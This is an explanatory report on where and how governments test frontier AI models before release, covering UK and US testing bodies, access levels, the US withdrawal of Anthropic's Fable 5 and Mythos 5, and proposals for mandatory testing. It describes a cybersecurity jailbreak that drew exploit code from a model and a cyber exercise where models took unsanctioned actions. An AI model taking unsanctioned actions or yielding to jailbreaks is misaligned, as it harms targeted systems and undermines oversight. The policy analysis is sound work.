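# Where AI Systems Should Be Tested Before Release: Home-Country Testing, Host-Country Testing and the Recognition of Test Results

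## What testing before release involves, and what "home" and "host" mean

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers test their own models, and many also let private evaluators test them. Since 2023 governments have done some of the testing too, mainly of frontier models, which are the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Two government bodies do much of this work: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI's newer name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

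Most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China, and people use them nearly everywhere. A government whose citizens use a foreign model can test it, rely on a test by the developer's own government, share the testing with other governments, or go without a test. It will find it hard to choose well among these options without knowing what a test involves.

### What a government tester does

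Testers first need access to a model, and in Britain they get it because companies agree to give it. In evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told MPs in July 2026 that he knew of no country, "certainly outside the United States", that sees models before release because a statute requires it. CAISI also works through agreements with developers. The next section covers how free companies are to refuse the US government.

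Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends the model questions or tasks and reads its responses, as a customer would. Sometimes the developer also gives the tester privileges that customers lack, such as a model without the filters that screen prompts and answers, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. With grey-box access, the tester can see or change some of the model's inner workings, for example by viewing the probability the model gives to each possible next word or by training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access lets the tester see and alter all of the model's internal computations. Writers differ on whether it includes a copy of the weights, the trained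 numbers that make up the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include the weights, along with training data and development documents. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

The helpful-only version matters because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may only have learned to decline, and ordinary queries will not always show which. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that AISI had helpful-only variants of OpenAI's GPT-5 and could read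 the reasoning of the system that monitored the model for safety. Private evaluators seem to get less access than government ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest access any outside evaluator received to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was black-box with the filters off.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who sees next-word probabilities can work out something of the model's size and design, and a helpful-only model could be misused to cause serious harm. Hurel and colleagues count seven kinds of security risk in outside access, including theft of the model and compromised login credentials. Their study covers only private evaluators, but developers presumably worry at least as much about employees of a foreign state.

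The rest of the access is to internal documents, which Charnock and colleagues group under training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the company's own test results, and its safety measures. A company may disclose very little. OpenAI once only assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With the fullest disclosure, a company would hand over complete internal reports and transcripts, which would let an outsider check whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

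The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes what its testers looked for. They gave priority to whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether models could act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight. They also examined effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs, and tried to break the models' safeguards. The methods ranged from cheap to expensive. Testers began with automated question sets, using another AI model to grade the answers against rubrics from human experts. In agent tests, they gave the model software tools and a multi-step job, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it had to find a hidden item on a target computer system. Human specialists then probed the model by hand. The most expensive method was the uplift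 study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as an internet search.

All of this depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes, with tools, prompts or extra training, to bring out a model's full abilities. AISI admitted in the same post that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach that ceiling. Money is part of the problem. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But strong elicitation also makes the tested system less like the product that customers will use. In a cyber exercise that same month, AISI allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's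 Mythos 5. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) cautions that those conditions limit how far the figures apply to ordinary use. Any law that required testing would have to specify whether the test covers the bare model or the model with its tools, passwords and network connections.

Testers have little time before a model's release. AISI planned for three tiers of testing: automated checks that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting; fuller tests of one to two weeks when the automated checks find something concerning; and exhaustive testing over several weeks when a model is far more capable than earlier ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers get much less time in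 practice. AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses. Longer testing delays release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version the testers never saw. In July 2026 the MP Charlie Maynard raised both problems with Narayan. Maynard said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

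The tests have no pass mark. AISI wrote that the science was "too nascent" for a test to certify a model as safe, so a second government that receives its findings gets observations made under particular conditions. The UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings go to the companies, national security agencies and foreign counterparts. Some also become public. AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and companies print summaries in their own safety documents. But when an MP asked in January 2026 which other developers had given AISI early access, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according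 to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Four questions inside "who should test?"

Arguments about which country should test a model often treat four separate questions as one: who carries out the test, where the model and the testers physically are, whose standard they apply, and who may delay or forbid the release. The answers can involve different countries.

A government can test models from developers based in other countries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no authority over American developers but still tests their models. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so neither government was testing a model from its own country.

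Testers do not have to be near the model either. A team in London can query a model on servers in Virginia without moving the weights. Location matters when a test relies on classified information. Government testers can build classified knowledge of weapons or threats into their tests, which private firms mostly cannot, and CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified environments. A foreign tester would not normally have access to those environments or to the knowledge used to design the tests.

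A standard consists of rules for how to test and a level of danger beyond which action is required. Europe's 20 business days are part of the testing rules. An American company that signs the code accepts this European expectation wherever its evaluators are based. There is less to borrow on the level of danger. AISI began work on thresholds in its first year, hoping to define in advance which results would count as crossing one, and described this as a longer-term ambition.

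The power to test a model is separate from the power to stop its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it over a cybersecurity-related jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the company restored access worldwide on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. AISI had tested the same model but had no power to restrict it. "We cannot stop those models", Narayan told the committee. Britain has no general system of prior approval for AI as it has for medicines. In earlier evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan explained that AISI assesses models before release, while regulators mostly check compliance afterwards. The EU has stronger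 powers, discussed in a later section, but they concern its own market.

So British testers can examine an American model on American servers, on a timetable that the EU recommends, but only the US government can order the company to withhold the model worldwide.

### Home country and host country

A developer's home country is the country whose government has legal authority over it, usually the one where it has its headquarters. A host country is any other country where people can get or use the model. "Host" refers to where the users are, not where the servers are. The United States is the home country of OpenAI and a host country for Kimi, and most countries are hosts for every frontier model. The EU can count as a single host, since it makes and enforces AI rules for its members.

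The definitions are easy to apply to a company like OpenAI but harder to apply to Google DeepMind. The laboratory began as an independent company in London, where it still has its headquarters, and Google bought it in 2014. The location of its headquarters therefore suggests that its home is Britain, while control of the company suggests the United States. Officials in both countries tend to treat it as American. NIST's announcement lists Google DeepMind among "leading U.S. AI labs", and Narayan told MPs that none of the three big developers that give AISI access, including Google DeepMind, is in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". Narayan's description fits Google better than it fits the laboratory. Parliament could pass a law binding the laboratory's London staff and premises, which it could not do to a company with no presence in Britain. Google DeepMind is probably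 best described as having one home government in practice, the American one, and a second, the British one, that has so far chosen to act as a host.

A model may also run in a country that is neither home nor host. Suppose an American company serves customers in Kenya from a data centre in Ireland. Kenya is the host, and Ireland is also a host only if people there use the model. Irish courts could order the operator to switch off the machines, but this gives Ireland little leverage because the company could probably serve Kenya from somewhere else. Having data centres on a country's soil also does not guarantee that it can rely on them. Britain has a good deal of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it "to depend on when it matters most", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), a summary of a briefing for Parliament.

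Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, are even harder to fit to these definitions. Say a Chinese company publishes a model, and a firm in Singapore trains the refusals out of it and offers the result under a new name in Brazil. China is home to the original developer, Singapore is home to the developer of the altered model, and Brazil is host to a product that may behave very differently from the model Chinese testers examined. If whoever altered the model is anonymous, the altered version has no identifiable home. The original tester can anticipate some of these changes by fine-tuning the model before release, as others might do later, and Charnock and colleagues think the access needed for this is especially valuable for open-weight models. No government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Narayan made a similar point about Chinese open models,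 over which Britain has "no statutory ambit", and concluded that countries must harden their own defences as well as test.

A developer can use a new model internally before releasing it. During that time there is no host country in the ordinary sense, though a stolen copy or an escaped cyberattack could still cause harm abroad. Because of such risks, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside audits should cover internal use as well as products. The Future of Life Institute found that one company's external safety tests finished before release but after broad internal deployment. Only the home government is well placed to examine a model earlier, unless the company's staff abroad also use it. CAISI has already evaluated some unreleased models, but a rule that requires testing only at release would miss the period of internal use.

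### The Bletchley plan and the options since

The idea that governments should divide this work goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a testing plan, which Britain published as the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries included the United States and Britain but not China. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed within their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to share the outcomes with the countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. Those countries would remain just as responsible for protecting their own citizens. In the terms above, the home government makes sure the model is tested and shares the results with host governments, which keep their existing powers.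 Britain set up what is now AISI as its contribution.

The plan bound nobody. In its press release the UK Government presented it as a move away from leaving judgments of safety "solely with the companies", which was true as far as it went. But the plan contained no answer for a home government that declines to test, or that tests and keeps the results to itself, and none for a host that reads the results and disagrees. The arrangements that governments could adopt instead, by law or by agreement, come down to five:

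1. The home government alone tests, and other countries recognise the result, which means that they accept it in place of a test of their own.
2. Every host that wants assurance runs its own test on its own terms, and the developer deals with each of them.
3. The home government tests first and hosts add only what that test left out, such as performance in local languages or attacks on their particular infrastructure. The Bletchley plan comes closest to this.
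4. Two or more governments test the same model together. AISI and its American counterpart did this with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the AI Security Institute also lists an international joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025.
5. Countries hand the job to a shared international tester. No such body exists. The nearest thing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common good practice and leaves the testing of new models to its members.

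## How the United States tests its own developers' models first

The United States is the most complete working example of home-country testing. Five of the largest frontier developers are American companies or belong to one, and all five let CAISI test their models before release. They do so by agreement. No American statute requires testing, and CAISI cannot block a release. But "voluntary" has not fully described the American system since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier.

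### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

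The agreements let CAISI examine models before release, assess them again afterward and do research with the companies. NIST says specialists from other agencies can take part in evaluations and regularly give CAISI feedback through a standing group, the TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST lists several purposes for the work, including "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of AI competition between countries, though tracking that competition has little to do with protecting users. The Bletchley plan had expected a home government to share results with foreign governments, but NIST's announcement contains no commitment to do so.

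The legal basis for this testing is weak. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes the agreements as commitments rather than contracts, and says a company can leave them at any time. CAISI has no subpoena power, so a developer that found something alarming in its own model could lawfully keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway. CAISI also has fewer than 200 staff to examine the work of companies that employ tens of thousands of researchers.

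The Next Web suggests that the companies cooperate partly to head off legislation. They had also seen the government clash with one of them, Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The White House also pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the government had chosen to direct CAISI, after four days, reportedly because of Burns's connection to the company.

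### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government's main response was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

The scheme starts with a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify. Developers can ask about a model while still building it. If it qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. The partners' early access is supposed to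 help secure critical infrastructure before attackers get similar tools. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should have such help.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, and the order sets no interval between that access and public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry pushed for 14.

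Developers take part by choice. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without either an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

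The scheme is narrower than CAISI's agreements because its threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. The order does not name CAISI, but it requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. BGR notes that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation chain. An American developer may now deal with two sets of government testers, one in the Commerce Department with a broad remit and another led by the NSA with a narrow remit.

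The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes, and that no public criteria govern who becomes a trusted partner. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision to government agencies. Those centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they already work for the Defense Department, so the change would give the process more independence from developers than from the government.

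The agencies reportedly finished the details in early August, but the administration declined to publish them. For this reason, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the framework secretive. It is known not to cover open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration built it around cooperation with willing developers, which makes it a poor tool for dealing with Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Any home-country scheme has this limit, since the United States is only a host country for Chinese models.

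### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped it attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, for thousands of hours in total. It says none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

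Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

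The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published no evidence to counter its claims. Still, if the claim about Kimi is right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

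Anthropic trained a new filter. By the company's figures, the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export them. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

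The United States lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in return for commitments from the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

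### How export control works on a voluntary test

The government did not say which law it had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. The control imposed on 12 June was the first to apply to access to Anthropic's models, and it covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. It included foreigners living in America because export law treats giving controlled technology to a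 foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export".

The act probably does not extend that far. Anthropic describes the jailbreak as asking a model to look for flaws in a codebase, which seems remote from weapons of mass destruction. But the company complied and the government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so it seems no court ever considered the question.

A developer can still legally refuse a government test before releasing a model. But if it refuses and officials later become worried, the Commerce Department can send it a private letter banning foreign access to the model, effective immediately. The department does not have to test the model first or announce in advance what result it would consider too dangerous. Since a company that sells to the public cannot easily sort its users by nationality, the ban can shut the model down at home as well. The developer has much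 less to lose by giving the government's testers early access.

The two biggest cases of June fit this account. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they could test both before broad release. It also offered computing power for government research and staff to work beside the testers. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The broad launch had to wait for what Axios described on 8 July as a green light from the administration.

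*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events together amount to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". It also argues that this regime starkly contradicts the order of 2 June. That second claim goes too far, because the order says only that its own section on frontier models authorises no licence. A later section preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export powers.

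The argument is stronger as an account of the pressure on companies, though it rests on one withdrawal and one delayed launch within a single month. The word "licence" also suggests more order than there was. A company with a licence normally knows it may go ahead, but Anthropic had let the US government test Fable 5 before launch and the model was still withdrawn. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the administration's approach the worst version of a licensing system, one that acts after release and without agreed thresholds. A voluntary test is now close to a condition of releasing a model abroad, because a developer would be reckless to refuse one, but passing it does not guarantee that the model will stay available.

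### The dispute over British access

Britain's AISI had tested Fable 5, but in September it did not get access to Anthropic's next model of this kind, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to bring in more partners, domestic and international. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access.

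On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, says Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The US came first "because they're American companies", the official said, and this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

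On 25 September a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The report therefore has a source in each government, but neither government announced the request. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Later accounts disagree about how firm the request was. Stan and Reuters write that the White House "asked" the companies to stop sharing models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it "ordered" them to stop and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the September launches as a second setback for AISI after Mythos 5.1. "Request" has better support because it comes from Politico's original report. But after June, a company that had lost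 two models because of a private letter from Washington might not have seen much difference between a request and an order.

The earlier record casts doubt on the claim that this had always been American policy. AISI and its American counterpart had tested OpenAI's o1 together, and both governments had tested Fable 5 before launch, though Anthropic did not say who began first. Perhaps American testers had usually had a short head start, and the White House now wanted a longer one. The order of 2 June supports this reading, because it gives the government its 30 days before any "other trusted partners" see a model. The order does not specify whether a foreign agency can be a trusted partner, but if officials regarded AISI as one, the request in September applied the June scheme to an ally.

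The British government seems to have responded mostly in private. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits the later reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. In public, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards. Narayan prepared a speech for 12 October arguing that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and drafted amendments to a cyber security bill that would require more of infrastructure operators in reporting AI-related breaches. None of this would give AISI a right to see an American model, and Britain now had a recent example to support its fear of losing access altogether.

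On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. In Butcher's summary, the administration "reinstated" AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters story, makes the more cautious claim that American developers can give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. In that account, Washington has dropped an objection, and the companies still decide whether to share anything.

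The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. Reuters attributed the reversal to the Telegraph alone and had no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither Reuters nor Butcher gives any terms. Both governments could be satisfied if American testers went first and British testers followed before release, but the October reports do not show that the governments agreed to this.

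### Proposals for a mandatory test

Most of the American proposals would replace this mixture of agreements, requests and letters with a statute. They differ on whether the tester should be able to stop a release.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines, clause by clause, a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the plan, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess their abilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk, and it could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. The law would also set out when a new version needed another evaluation.

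CAISI would have to finish testing by a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sees this as the plan's weakest point. The requirement would be least effective when CAISI was most overloaded, because developers could release models it had been too busy to examine as freely as models it had examined and found nothing wrong with. Developers would still be liable, but liability would not undo a catastrophe. Khan suggests either funding CAISI in line with its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it is late.

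OpenAI's default has some merit. Without one, an underfunded agency could delay releases indefinitely just by working slowly, and Khan grants that keeping a single government censor out of the decision is a legitimate aim. A fixed extension seems better, though, because it would limit the delay and still give the testers a chance to finish. Much would also depend on the length of the original deadline, which the plan leaves open. Even a 30-day deadline would be an improvement if CAISI regularly met it, because outside testers usually get so little time.

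Whether CAISI could do this may depend on money. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Computing power for the tests would take the smaller part of that. Hiring people whom AI companies also want and building classified computing facilities would be harder. But CAISI would have only about five frontier developers to cover, and Khan argues that at this scale government staff could do assessments that OpenAI's plan would give to a new industry of certified private assessors.

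OpenAI's plan would have federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks, including California's SB 53, which is already in force. If Congress did that before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would no longer apply and no federal test would be ready to replace them.

Anthropic proposed a stronger system eight days after OpenAI. The government would test models and could block or reverse the release of any that failed, an arrangement Khan compares to the Federal Aviation Administration's regime for aircraft. Two days after making the proposal, Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5. The company said in a statement that evening that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It said the letter did not meet that standard.

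The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion despite its criticism. It accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate, and it would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address parts of the problem.

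The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe a set of safety commitments that Trump published on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed them, but Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not. The commitments include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the administration was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

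A compulsory American test would again raise the question from September of whether foreign testers must wait for American testers to go first. A clause in OpenAI's plan would let companies keep sharing models with trusted outside evaluators and "testing partners" before or alongside CAISI's review. The clause probably covers British testers, since the plan mentions OpenAI's partnership with AISI elsewhere. If Congress adopted the clause with that meaning, the White House would find it harder to ask companies to make AISI wait.

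## Whether other countries can rely on the home government's test

A White House official defended the September request to keep new models from British testers by saying that the companies were American. That gives other countries no reason to trust an American test. There are better reasons to trust one, and a host government that accepted them would skip its own test and let people use a foreign model because the developer's government had examined it and raised no concerns.

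### Legal power over the developer

A company can turn testers away, or show them a tamer version of its model, unless some government can order it to cooperate. Before the company has sold anything abroad, only its home government can give that order. So the home government should run the test, and other countries should use the result.

Both premises are mostly true. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could control AI models in use, notes that a country's rules bind a foreign provider only if it sells or operates there. Many host countries have no such rules. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found four with draft laws on evaluating models. None had passed, and Chile's had been before its legislature since 2024. Washington has power even without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should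 Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress agree that the voluntary American scheme works as compulsory preapproval, though the two think tanks usually differ politically.

Europe's experience with Mythos shows how little power a host country may have. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the spring preview went mainly to American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to government agencies. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argues in an article for the think tank CEPA that a closed preview may keep a model outside the EU AI Act, because the Act's obligations begin when a developer places the model on the European market. Yet a hacker who got hold of Mythos could attack a European hospital even if Europeans could not buy it.

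According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would get access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act. But if Ilves is right about closed previews, its powers might not have covered Mythos.

Host countries need the home government to be able to stop a release, but that is no reason for them to give up testing. Even if only the home government can order a stop, it can act on someone else's findings. Washington withdrew Fable 5 after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, and a report from AISI would have served just as well.

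A home government's legal power also protects foreigners only if the government wants to use it for them, and it usually wants its own developers to win. In the order of 2 June, the White House credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI's new mandate included representing American interests abroad against burdensome rules. A European regulator that relied on CAISI's tests would depend on a body whose duties include resisting European regulation.

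That is a reason to distrust a lenient test, although in June the same government took an American company's best product off the market for 18 days. Transformer suspected that officials were not very worried about the model and were pursuing their feud with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through the model of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Neither offers evidence that a test result was distorted, but a foreign government cannot tell whether a verdict, harsh or lenient, was based on the model or on the company's standing in Washington.

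The home government's policy can also change quickly. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes how the Trump administration rescinded Biden-era requirements, promised to stay out of the industry's way, and then began intervening case by case without clear rules. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI institute in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name", according to his colleague MacKenzie. Carson was right about testing, since the renamed institute, CAISI, continued and expanded its programme. But over the same period Britain went from testing jointly with the Americans to being shut out, at least briefly. A host country needs to keep its own access, or at least its access to the results, and Carson's reassurance does not cover that.

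### Models in use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use their most advanced systems inside the company before selling them. A model can do damage during that time, but foreign governments can't yet block its sale in their markets or buy it to examine it. If any government is to test the model then, it has to be the home government.

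OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and Anthropic's staff made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before customers saw it. These internal versions can be more dangerous than the released product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that they often run with fewer safeguards and may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. They also change over time because staff keep training them and connecting them to new tools. A test just before release examines the model after months of such use, and perhaps in a safer form than the one staff used.

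Home governments have made little use of this advantage. Kwon and Casper compared the relevant laws and bills as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Regulators do not receive the underlying test data and cannot check the summaries. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

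Kwon and Casper add that officials cannot demand a model they do not know exists. That seems right for an industry with many developers. It matters less for five companies that CAISI already deals with, since CAISI can regularly ask each of them which models its staff are using. Under a voluntary agreement, however, the company can decline to answer.

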